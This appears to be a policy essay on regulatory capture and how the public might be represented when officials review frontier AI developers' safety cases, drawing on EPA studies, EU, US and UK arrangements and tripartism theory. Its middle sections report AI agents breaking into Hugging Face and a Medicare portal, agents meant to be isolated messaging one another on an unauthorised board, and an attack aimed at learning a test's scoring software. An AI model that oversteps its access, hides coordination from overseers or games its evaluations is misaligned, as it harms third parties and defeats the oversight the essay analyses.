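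Neutral officials may work hard out of professional pride. But Matthew Stephenson argued in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design* that public officials' private incentives to gather information may not match society's interest in having it.

The two advocates in the example are also equally good at finding evidence. An opponent without access to the model or the company's records might succeed 4 per cent of the time instead of 40, and would then need ten times the bonus to make the search worthwhile. Opposed advocates would improve a safety-case review only if the weaker side had access as well as a motive.

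### When there is too much to read

Disclosure can also widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, defined information capture as using excessive information, and the burden of dealing with it, to gain control over a regulator's decision. She was writing about rulemaking by American agencies and drew mainly on the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

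The law requires an agency to consider everything people submit and sets almost no limit on how much they can submit. A company that can afford the lawyers and engineers therefore loses nothing by submitting more. As the file grows, groups with less money can no longer pay anyone to read it, so they drop out. Officials, who may be overwhelmed themselves, then hear mostly from those who produced the material.

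This can happen even when officials are determined to resist industry pressure and no company intends it. A developer that attaches 5,000 pages of test logs to a safety case to be thorough may exclude a residents' group as effectively as one that does so cynically. Carpenter and Moss require intent in their definition of capture, so it would not cover the developer that was only being thorough.

Wagner then helped to measure who takes part. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011), in *Rulemaking in the Shade*, examined 90 EPA rules that limit toxic air pollution from industry. Before the EPA published a proposed rule, it had an average of 84 informal contacts with industry, such as meetings, calls and letters. Formal requests for information produced another 86 written communications per rule. The averages for informal contacts with state regulators and public interest groups were 9 and 0.7. (Wagner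 and colleagues put industry's lead over the public interest groups at 170 to one or more, but their own averages for informal contacts give 120 to one.)

After publication, anybody could comment. Industry submitted an average of 35 comments per rule, and public interest groups 2.4. Industry commented on every rule, while public interest groups commented on 48 per cent of them.

One reason for the early contacts was that the EPA needed help. An official quoted in the study said the agency worked closely with industry because "we don't fully understand what the hell we are regulating". In another case, a company spent about nine months writing a 300-page draft regulation, with technical data, and submitted it before the EPA had really begun its own process.

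The EPA also changed its proposals in industry's favour. Of the significant changes it made after receiving comments, 83 per cent weakened the rule. It rejected about a third of the suggestions to weaken a rule and more than half of those to strengthen one.

These figures are less reliable than the counts of contacts. Law students classified the changes, and on one measure their agreement score was only 0.36, while Wagner and colleagues wanted about 0.75. The method also could not distinguish large changes from small ones, and the EPA may have made its proposals stricter than it wanted because it expected to bargain. The contact counts may be incomplete because the agency had no duty to log early contacts, but only a great many unrecorded meetings with public interest groups would close a gap that large.

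Groups that lost the argument rarely got a second hearing in court. Wagner's companion study, *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, found that courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the same 90 rules.

The review of a single AI model usually has no public stage, so the entire process could consist of private exchanges like those that industry dominated at the EPA.

### Access to frontier developers in late 2026

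Outsiders can see inside frontier developers mostly because the developers let them. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reported in August 2024 that the two companies would give the institute, a government body, access to major new models before and after release. The arrangement was voluntary and mainly addressed hidden facts about the models. By querying a model, officials may learn what it can do, but not how the company tested it or what happened during training.

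In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to doing so, and OpenAI promised to follow. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic announced on 15 October that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reported that Anthropic is also encouraging its employees to share information with the six as they would with colleagues. This access could reveal a good deal about the company's conduct.

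METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic has given up any veto over METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question these redactions in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of an Anthropic risk report, needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic is also planning an intermediate tier, whose members would see more than SecureBio and could publish without approval.

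Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the permanent inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison is generous, because bank inspectors answer to a public authority, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. CNA also reported that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. METR negotiated better terms, but another developer could offer worse ones or none. OpenAI likewise entered its November contracts with Apollo Research and three other auditors voluntarily.

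Six people may also have more material than they can read. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs argued that the METR team would spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal reports and results, and that some things would go unreviewed. Krell has an interest in the demand for more auditing because his firm sells security services, but Wagner described the same difficulty, and it can arise here even if Anthropic does not try to cause it.

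METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face had already shown what access to records can add. OpenAI's agents carried out the break-in between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

METR reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the attack's main purpose was to learn how the test's scoring software worked, rather than to steal the answers.

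A regulator could not have reconstructed any of this by querying the finished model. A stricter duty to disclose could not have produced the information in the first days either, when the victim knew about the attack but OpenAI did not yet know that it was responsible. METR has no legal power to demand a company's records, so the next investigation of this kind will also depend on the developer's cooperation.

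### The delay over the Medicare breach

OpenAI found another incident, in Australia, when it reviewed its agents' past behaviour. On 19 June 2026, local time, an agent that OpenAI had asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

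Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes what happened next, based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching billions of evaluation and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, in an email to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the following afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

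The email came 83 days after the breach. OpenAI may have been unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days, but for at least 29 it knew and the Australian government did not. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, and agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the email.

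In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI had tried to devise a standard for its own "voluntary actions". The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reported that OpenAI would support the compulsory breach reporting that the government was considering.

A legal deadline for reporting breaches would shorten the 29 days after discovery. OpenAI showed that it could act faster when it alerted the state of New South Wales to a different breach within 48 hours. But a deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten the 54 days before it, and might even reward a company for looking less carefully. To shorten that earlier period, a regulator would need rules on how closely developers monitor their agents. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests.

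### Putting the burden of proof on developers

A safety case already puts the burden of proof on the developer, so the regulator does not have to discover everything itself. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for regulating in a similar way. It distinguishes high-level principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", from specific rules, such as a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities using a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and give developers more certainty, but they can go out of date quickly, and companies may comply with them without making anything safer.

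Schuett and colleagues recommend that policymakers begin mainly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor developers' compliance, and urgently build regulators' capacity. Over time, rules would probably replace many of the principles. They reason that the risks are poorly understood, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve them. They also assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules.

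If the regulator refuses approval whenever a developer fails to prove its model is safe, a developer that withholds its test results will be refused. In the example with five levels of danger, developers at levels 4 and 5 would gain nothing by passing for developers that had run no tests, because the regulator would reject untested models too. Developers would then have a reason to run the tests. Some safe models would be rejected for lack of evidence, and this would be hardest on the companies that could least afford to produce it.

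Another drawback is that the regulator would rely even more on the developer's expertise, and that reliance already makes capture more likely. An official who could not have designed a good test may still spot an obvious omission. But subtler faults, such as a prompt that fails to bring out what a model can do, are much harder to catch for someone who has not run similar tests.

The regulator would depend on developers most at the start, when the principles are broadest and it has the fewest experts. Schuett and colleagues accept that some requirements could be rules from the beginning. A requirement to keep a full register of the tests a developer has run would be a good candidate, because it would prevent selective reporting without requiring the regulator to know which tests are best. The regulator would still need a way to check that the register was complete, such as access to the developer's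 computer logs.

### What a public representative would see

Even if the regulator overcame these difficulties and learned nearly everything developers know, it would still know a great deal that a public representative did not.

The representative might not know there was anything to ask about. Wagner and colleagues suggest that public interest groups may not realise the EPA has started work on a rule, because they do not receive the information requests it sends to companies. A regulator and a developer could similarly spend several meetings agreeing which tests a safety case should contain, months before anyone else heard of the model.

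Information moved slowly in Australia even between public bodies. The country's AI Safety Institute, which has existed since early 2026, learned of the Medicare breach nine days after OpenAI's email. The day before the institute learned of it, Services Australia's chief information security officer wrote in a text message that he would ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publish anything about the breach without the other's consent. His caution was reasonable, because his team was still checking how far the agent had got. But such an agreement would have let the company and the agency decide together when Australians found out.

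Confidentiality will sometimes be justified in a safety-case review too, particularly where the evidence explains how to misuse a model. A right like METR's, to dispute a redaction publicly without revealing the redacted material, would let a representative warn people that something was missing. But the representative can't use that right without knowing that the regulator has left something out. If the regulator has seen all ten results for a model and its summary describes only four passes, the representative is no better informed than a regulator that lets the developer choose which results to share. A list of the ten tests, even without results, would let the representative ask about the other six.

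## Where the public has a place in frontier AI oversight today

As of early December 2026, the main laws on frontier AI in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom give nobody the job of speaking for the public when officials examine a developer's evidence of safety. Outsiders have smaller roles. Depending on the place, they can sit on an advisory body, warn officials, read what a developer publishes or audit its conduct.

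One can judge how close such a role comes to representation by asking who speaks for the public, what they may see, what they may do, and who appoints and pays them. Officials, auditors and scientific experts do not count, because speaking for the public is not their task. The table covers arrangements that governments or companies have adopted, including some that have not yet taken effect.

| Arrangement | Who speaks for the public | What outsiders may see | What outsiders may do | Who appoints and pays them |
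|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU advisory forum | Civil society members, alongside industry and academics | No right to developers' safety documents | Give advice on request | The European Commission appoints; the AI Act does not provide for pay |
| EU scientific panel | Nobody, but independent experts take part | Information the Commission obtains for them | Send a reasoned alert about a model | The Commission selects |
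| California's SB 53 | Nobody | Published frameworks and reports | Report a serious incident | No post to fill |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nobody | Published frameworks and a state office's annual reports | No formal role | No post to fill |
| Illinois' SB 315, with audits from 2028 | Nobody, but an auditor takes part | Evidence of compliance, for the auditor | Check compliance | The auditor must be independent |
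| UK AI Security Institute | Nobody | No right to its evidence | No formal role | The government runs the institute |
| White House Accord | Nobody, but an auditor takes part | What the company shows its auditor | Monitor model safety | The company hires the auditor |
| Super Intelligence Force | Consumer, religious and public interest groups, if officials consult them | No right announced | Give their views | No post to fill |

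### Advice and alerts in the European Union

The European Union comes closest to having a regulator that receives safety cases. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, and the AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to meet these duties.

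Under the Code, a developer sends the AI Office its safety framework and, by the time a model goes on the market, a Model Report. In the report, the developer must explain why it considers the model's risks acceptable, what safety margin it has allowed and under what conditions its reasoning would no longer hold. It must also describe how it decided to go ahead, including whether anyone outside the company had a say. The report contains most of what a safety case would, but the developer need not wait for the AI Office to approve it.

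The public sees much less. Developers publish summaries only as far as needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may leave out sensitive commercial information.

Article 67 of the AI Act provides for an advisory forum with members from industry, start-ups, civil society and academia. The Commission appoints them for two years and must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. The forum meets at least twice a year and writes opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, which consists of member state representatives. A consumer organisation on the forum could press for stricter guidance on Model Reports, but it would have no right to read one. Members also need recognised expertise in AI, so a patients' group or a trade union would qualify only if it had someone with that expertise.

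Article 68 of the EU AI Act creates a scientific panel of experts who must be independent of AI developers. Under Article 90, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", giving the facts and its reasons, if it suspects that a model poses a concrete and identifiable risk at the level of the Union. It might do this, for example, if it suspected that a model on the European market helps novices write malware far more often than its developer reported. The Commission may then demand documents, evaluate the model itself and require the developer to reduce the risk or withdraw the model. The panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information the panel needs from a developer.

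An official who has found a flaw has more reason to disclose it if the panel might find it too. But Article 90 permits the Commission to act on an alert and does not require it to. The alert also goes to the AI Office, not the public. If the AI Office had come to favour a developer, the panel would be raising its concern with the people responsible.

The Commission selects panel members for their scientific knowledge and requires them to be impartial, so they cannot take the side of the people at risk. They can warn that a model is more dangerous than its developer claims, but when everyone agrees how dangerous it is, they have no more authority than anyone else to say whether that danger is acceptable.

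### Publication and audits in American states

American states have focused on making developers publish information and, more recently, on audits. Several bipartisan bills in Congress would require independent audits, incident reports and tests before release, but none has become law, according to the lawyer Tam in *United States*.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks and outside evaluators' role in it. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if lives are in imminent danger. Members of the public can also report such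 incidents to the office.

SB 53 also makes omissions easier to notice. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

California does not approve models before release, however, so these readers have no hearing at which to object. Someone who finds a gap in a developer's report can write to a newspaper or to the attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a company that has told the truth and followed its own framework has not broken the law, even if the framework accepts more risk than most Californians would.

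New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish similar documents and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It also creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and issue annual reports. The office could become a well-informed regulator, but its staff will be officials rather than members of the public.

Illinois goes further on verification. Its SB 315 requires annual independent compliance audits from 2028, according to Tam. Suppose a developer's framework allows a release when the yearly chance of a catastrophe is below one in 100,000. An auditor can check whether the developer estimated that chance honestly and whether it held back a model that exceeded the limit. The auditor has no reason to ask whether the limit should have been one in ten million, because that is not a question of compliance.

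A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, dealt with AI auditors. In the version legislators debated that year, auditors would enrol with a state agency, and anyone could report an enrolled auditor for misconduct. The public could then complain about a bad audit, but not about a risk that a properly conducted audit had confirmed.

### The United Kingdom's institute without a statute

The United Kingdom has no law specific to frontier AI. Its AI Security Institute, a government body, tests advanced models that developers agree to share. The law firm TLT (2026) wrote in October that British policymakers still preferred practical tools and risk frameworks to prescriptive rules for AI.

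The institute's experts work for and answer to the government. In September, for example, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that Leung would also advise the government's AI Taskforce on security. Combining the posts may help technical findings reach ministers quickly, but it does not help the public learn what the institute found. Without a statute, nobody has a legal right to be heard before a model is released.

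### Voluntary commitments in Washington

The federal government has moved between negotiating with developers and leaving them to police themselves. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of some frontier models before release (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI called it an important step. The company's head of global affairs added that democratic institutions should develop safety frameworks with "broad stakeholder input" (Fortune, 2026).

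Officials did more that month than the voluntary order suggests. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that export controls led Anthropic to disable two models temporarily, and that OpenAI significantly changed another model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies complained that the government had overreacted, which is evidence that it was not simply doing what the industry wanted. But these were private dealings over particular models, where a public representative might matter most.

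The approach changed in September, when executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. ("Super intelligence" is now the administration's official term for AI.) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, set up an internal team to check the controls, and accept outside evaluation. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December that each would hire an external auditor by the end of the month and aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance by 31 January 2027.

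Each company chooses both its auditor and the directors on that committee. An independent director may be less attached to a product launch than the managers are, but still has a duty to the company. There is also no regulator to receive the auditor's findings.

The administration has mentioned public interest groups once. When Trump created the Super Intelligence Force in October, he asked it to coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, religious organisations, public interest groups, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, said it was still unknown whether the new role would include developing safety standards or reviewing models.

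The Super Intelligence Force consists of senior officials under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. The period ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. The Force asked the president's science advisers for a report on risks and is building a system for developers to report hacks, breaches and other incidents. A consumer group could influence general policy if officials consulted it during this period. To challenge a particular safety case, the group would need to know that the case existed and have a right to comment before the decision.

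### Plans for an industry-funded body

Several proposals would create a new organisation to examine frontier models or change who sits on the boards of the companies that build them. The table includes three from 2025.

| Proposal | Who would speak for the public | What outsiders would see | What outsiders would do | Who would appoint and pay them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1405, 2025 version | Nobody | What clients show their auditors | Audit; anyone could report misconduct | Clients would hire auditors |
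| SB 813, 2025 version | Nobody in particular | What developers show private certifiers | Certify developers | The state would designate certifiers |
| Dean Ball's private governance framework | Nobody in particular | What developers show private certifiers | Set standards, audit and certify | A government commission would license certifiers |
| Demis Hassabis's standards body | Nobody; technical experts would form the board | Models up to 30 days before release | Test for dangerous capabilities | Industry would provide most of the money |
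| Treasury-backed regulator | Not settled | Not settled | Vet models | Funding not settled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Nobody so far | Not settled | Set standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are setting it up |
| Pramila Jayapal's charter framework | A public-interest advocate and a union representative | What company directors see | Take part in board decisions | Charter fees would fund the regulator |

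In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body for frontier AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees brokerage firms. FINRA is a self-regulatory organisation. The industry funds it, and it sets and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, and would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had proved effective.

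At about the same time, the White House was considering a plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, to create a regulator that would report to the SEC. Claims Journal reported that Wall Street and Silicon Valley would have a larger part in setting safety standards, but that it was unclear how the regulator would be funded or what tests it would run. Banks worry about AI-assisted hacking, so they might oppose developers on some questions, but they would be acting for their own customers and shareholders rather than for everyone at risk.

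The plan stalled. According to unnamed sources cited in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织* (李, 2026), the heads of Meta and Nvidia openly opposed it. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government became more involved.

The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies were going ahead with the group without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reported that the authority was intended to set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that its enforcement powers were still undefined. According to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*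 (Daws, 2026), Clayton may permit the industry to establish a self-regulatory organisation, so official backing could still follow. By early December there had been no public report of a launch or a named board.

The candidates discussed in September suggest what kind of board the companies wanted. For the senior posts, 李 lists the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice, two former White House technology advisers and a venture capitalist, though the organisers had not yet approached all of them. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but METR already has staff working inside Anthropic, and the new authority would certify auditors, so an adviser could help write rules for their own organisation.

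Other companies object that the founders would write the rules for everyone. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for regulation. Rival companies have good reason to watch for standards that shut them out, but no particular reason to object to a standard that is too lax for everyone.

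### The case for private governance

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by the policy researcher Dean Ball, makes a fuller argument for private regulators. A government commission would license several private bodies, each of which would publish safety standards, certify developers that met them and audit those developers once a year. In return for joining voluntarily, developers would not be liable in lawsuits for injuries or property damage caused by other people misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The 2025 version of California's SB 813 similarly combined private certification with some protection in lawsuits.

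Ball thinks a specialised private body would know more about frontier AI than a general government regulator and could adapt faster, partly by using AI in its own work. Several such bodies could try different methods. A company that builds robots, or one that publishes its models for anyone to download, could choose a certifier that understood its products.

Developers would also be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier. To prevent this, the commission could revoke a certifier's licence for negligence, and all of its clients would then lose their legal protection. Suppose that each year this protection is worth $100 million to each developer, a lenient certifier saves each client $15 million, and each client has a 5 per cent chance of an accident bad enough for the certifier to lose its licence. A developer that was the only client would expect to lose $5 million a year, less than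 it saved. With four clients whose accidents were independent, the chance of at least one such accident would be 18.5 per cent (1 − 0.95⁴). Each client would then expect to lose $18.5 million a year, more than it saved, and would be better off leaving the lenient certifier.

This works only if developers believe the commission would use its power. There are few frontier developers, so one certifier might serve most of the industry, and revoking its licence would expose even its careful clients to lawsuits. Those clients would fight the decision hard, and nobody would have the job of arguing for it.

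The commission would include senior science officials and members appointed by Congress and the president, ideally academics and others from outside government. An appointed member could advocate for the people at risk, but Ball does not make that anyone's duty. He would also limit the commission to preventing physical injury and property loss, so that politicians could not use it for other purposes.

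Ball acknowledges that certifiers would need staff from the AI industry, some of whom might own shares in the companies they certified. He suggests making them sell those shares, barring recent industry employees from certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. These measures would reduce conflicts of interest, but a board could still consist entirely of people who shared the industry's outlook.

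Under his framework, victims would also mostly lose the right to sue a developer when a customer had done the damage. They could still sue over harm from a developer's own use of its models, which would seem to cover incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face. A lawsuit lets an injured person demand a company's documents and argue their own case in court, without anyone having to appoint them. Ball replies that about half the money in such cases goes on lawyers and other costs, that few cases reach trial, and that judges and juries with no expertise would be writing AI policy. He also notes that telephone companies do not pay for frauds committed by telephone.

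### Independence, access and legitimacy

Three experts, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, wrote the Council on Foreign Relations article in response to the FINRA-style plans of July 2026, but most of their criticisms also apply to Ball's private certifiers. They think an industry-funded body could work if its designers answer five questions about independence, national security, legitimacy, access and talent, and measurement.

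On independence, developers that fund their own evaluators have been compared to the companies that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA's rules require public governors to outnumber industry representatives on its board, but the article warns of "composition drift", in which public governors' own conflicts of interest gradually pull the board away from public priorities. Reserving seats for the public is therefore not enough without checks on who fills them.

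Developers currently grant evaluators access release by release and under confidentiality agreements, so evaluators can examine only what a company lets them see. Even with guaranteed access, a new body would have to find people who can test frontier models well, and most of them now work in industry. Ball expects a specialised private body to narrow the knowledge gap, but it would recruit from the same pool.

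Any regulator, public or private, would have difficulty evaluating models. Models soon reach the top scores on existing tests, evaluators often leave out how uncertain their results are, and a certificate is weak evidence about a model that has changed since it was issued. The regulator would also have access to unreleased models from every leading developer, which would make it a prime target for spies. Keeping its findings secret might allow intelligence agencies to dominate it, while avoiding sensitive work could leave dangerous capabilities unexamined. A public representative would need some way to review secret findings, because otherwise they would see the least information in the most dangerous cases.

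Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy disagree with Ball most clearly about legitimacy. They argue that the public would not trust a body that measured only what companies and security agencies fear and ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. Ball wants the narrow remit because he thinks a broad one would invite political interference and slow everything down. A body that took on every public concern about AI might never finish a review. But somebody has to decide which concerns to leave out, and under Ball's plan the legislature would do so once, when it passed the law.

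The three experts would separate writing safety standards from evaluating models and from providing the shared testing equipment. Industry could pay for the equipment, but AI companies should not fund the work of deciding what "safe" means. This matches the division between values and measurement in a safety case. A public representative could contribute most while the standards are being written, though someone would still have to challenge how evaluators applied them to a particular model.

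In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects more fundamentally to the authority planned by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. She argues that FINRA's self-regulation works only because the SEC oversees it, whereas no public body would have the power to correct the new authority if it set a weak standard or overlooked a breach. She also criticizes the government's role, because a few executives and officials are making the decisions in private and Ferguson now helps manage the government's relations with companies that his own agency is investigating. She wants oversight that is representative, transparent and accountable.

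Austin cites a Quinnipiac University poll in which 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Austin also cites a poll for the Wall Street Journal in which 57 per cent favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction while safeguards are put in place.

The 86 per cent figure is evidence that most people would give up some speed for independent checks, but it doesn't show how much they would give up or who they think should do the checking. Someone who supports independent standards might be content with Ball's private certifiers or the EU's scientific panel, and might never have considered a public representative. The lower support for federal regulation also suggests that many people want independent standards without wanting the government to set them immediately,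 although the polls asked different questions and may not be directly comparable.

### Seats for the public on company boards

Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has made the most direct proposal for giving the public a voice. Her National AI Charter Act, released in October 2026, is a legislative framework that has not been introduced as a bill. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), it would require every AI company to obtain a public charter and renew it every ten years. Congress would have to approve charters for companies worth $1 billion or more, and a new federal authority, funded by charter fees, would handle the other charters.

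Each company's board would have to include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. Directors normally see far more of a company's internal information than outsiders do, so a public-interest director might learn long before a regulator received the safety case that managers had dropped a troubling test or disagreed about a release.

Broadband Breakfast gives no method for choosing these directors. If the company chose them, it could pick an advocate who was unlikely to cause trouble. If unions and public interest groups chose them, they would have to settle which of them spoke for the public. Unions also represent workers, whose jobs may depend on a release or be threatened by it, and whose interests can differ from those of everyone else at risk. However they were chosen, the two directors could be outvoted, and they would owe loyalty to the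 company unless the law changed their duties. They might also be unable to tell anyone what they had learned.

Jayapal would also require federal approval for high-risk systems, after tests in isolated government facilities. Officials and certified nonprofits could test systems already in use. Her framework would create an approval step, which California's law lacks, but the public-interest advocate would sit on the applicant company's board rather than appear before the officials who decide on approval.

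## Why a third party might prevent capture, and what it needs

Tripartism is regulation in which a third party has formal rights alongside the regulator and the firm. It could put a public representative in front of the officials reviewing a safety case, which none of the main laws on frontier AI does. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992), in *Responsive Regulation*, developed the theory behind it. Ian Ayres, a lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, would give a public interest group three rights:

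- access to all the information the regulator has
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate
- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute under the relevant law

Their simplest example is workplace safety. An elected worker representative would accompany the inspector, attend the meeting at the end of the inspection and receive the report. If the inspector did not prosecute and had no good reason, the representative could bring the case instead. Most Australian states had recently moved in this direction. England relied heavily on private enforcement in the fourteenth and fifteenth centuries, and the US Congress revived it in the 1980s under the False Claims Act. Private citizens then brought a wave of cases, at first largely against defence contractors suspected of defrauding the government.

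Ayres and Braithwaite describe their case as purely theoretical and call for trials to find out where it holds.

### Why cooperation leaves room for capture

A regulator and a firm can both gain by cooperating. Ayres and Braithwaite illustrate this with a game, a simplified situation in which each side's result depends on what both do. They took the figures from political scientist John Scholz, who imagined a firm that emits sulphur. The firm can honour the purpose of the law or evade it, and the agency can be flexible or insist on every rule.

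| | Agency is flexible | Agency insists on every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm cooperates | 100 tons removed, at a cost of $2 million | 125 tons removed, at a cost of $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons removed, at a cost of $1 million | 75 tons removed, at a cost of $3 million |

If the firm and the agency met only once, the firm would save $1 million by evading and the agency would remove 25 more tons by insisting on every rule, whatever the other did. They would end up with 75 tons removed for $3 million, although both would prefer 100 tons for $2 million.

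If the agency and the firm deal with each other repeatedly, the agency can be flexible until the firm evades, then enforce strictly until the firm cooperates again. A firm that evades once saves $1 million in that round but pays an extra $2 million in the next, when it cooperates under strict enforcement. So evading benefits the firm only if the next round matters less than half as much to it as the present one, perhaps because there may not be a next round.

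In a safety-case review, a cooperative developer might volunteer a worrying test result that no rule required it to report, and a flexible regulator might drop a test that was no longer informative. To act this way, each needs to expect further dealings with the other, but repeated dealings also give them time to learn whether they can trust each other with favours.

An earlier study of 96 Australian regulators by Braithwaite and Peter Grabosky found that agencies were less likely to prosecute when they dealt with few firms in a single industry, sent the same inspectors each time and recruited many of them from that industry. A frontier AI regulator could easily meet all these conditions. Fewer prosecutions could reflect either productive cooperation or capture. Agencies often try to prevent capture by rotating staff or limiting their discretion, but both remedies make cooperation harder.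 Ayres and Braithwaite propose a third party to preserve cooperation while making favours riskier.

### When sympathy for a firm benefits the public

Ayres and Braithwaite model capture as the weight a regulator gives to the firm's interests. Suppose each side gets 5 for taking advantage of a cooperative partner, 4 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual hostility, and 0 for being taken advantage of. A regulator that gives no weight to the firm's interests will make needless demands on a cooperative firm, because doing so gets the regulator 5 instead of 4.

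If the regulator gives the firm's interests a weight of 30 per cent, those demands are worth only 3.5 to it (0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 0), so it stops making them. It still punishes a firm that evades the law, because strict enforcement is worth 3 and tolerating the evasion is worth only 1.5 (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 5). At a weight of 70 per cent, tolerating the evasion is worth 3.5, so the regulator no longer punishes it.

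Ayres and Braithwaite call a move from mutual hostility to cooperation "efficient capture", though it isn't capture under the usual definition, because the public gains. They use "inefficient capture" for a move from cooperation to tolerated evasion, which leaves society worse off. "Zero-sum capture" is a move from hostility to tolerated evasion. The firm gains and the public loses, and their combined payoff may rise or fall. In the example, it falls from 6 to 5.

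If the numbers were different, a regulator might start tolerating evasion before it stopped making needless demands. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore also want a professional culture in which officials disapprove of colleagues who harass cooperative firms or let evasive ones off.

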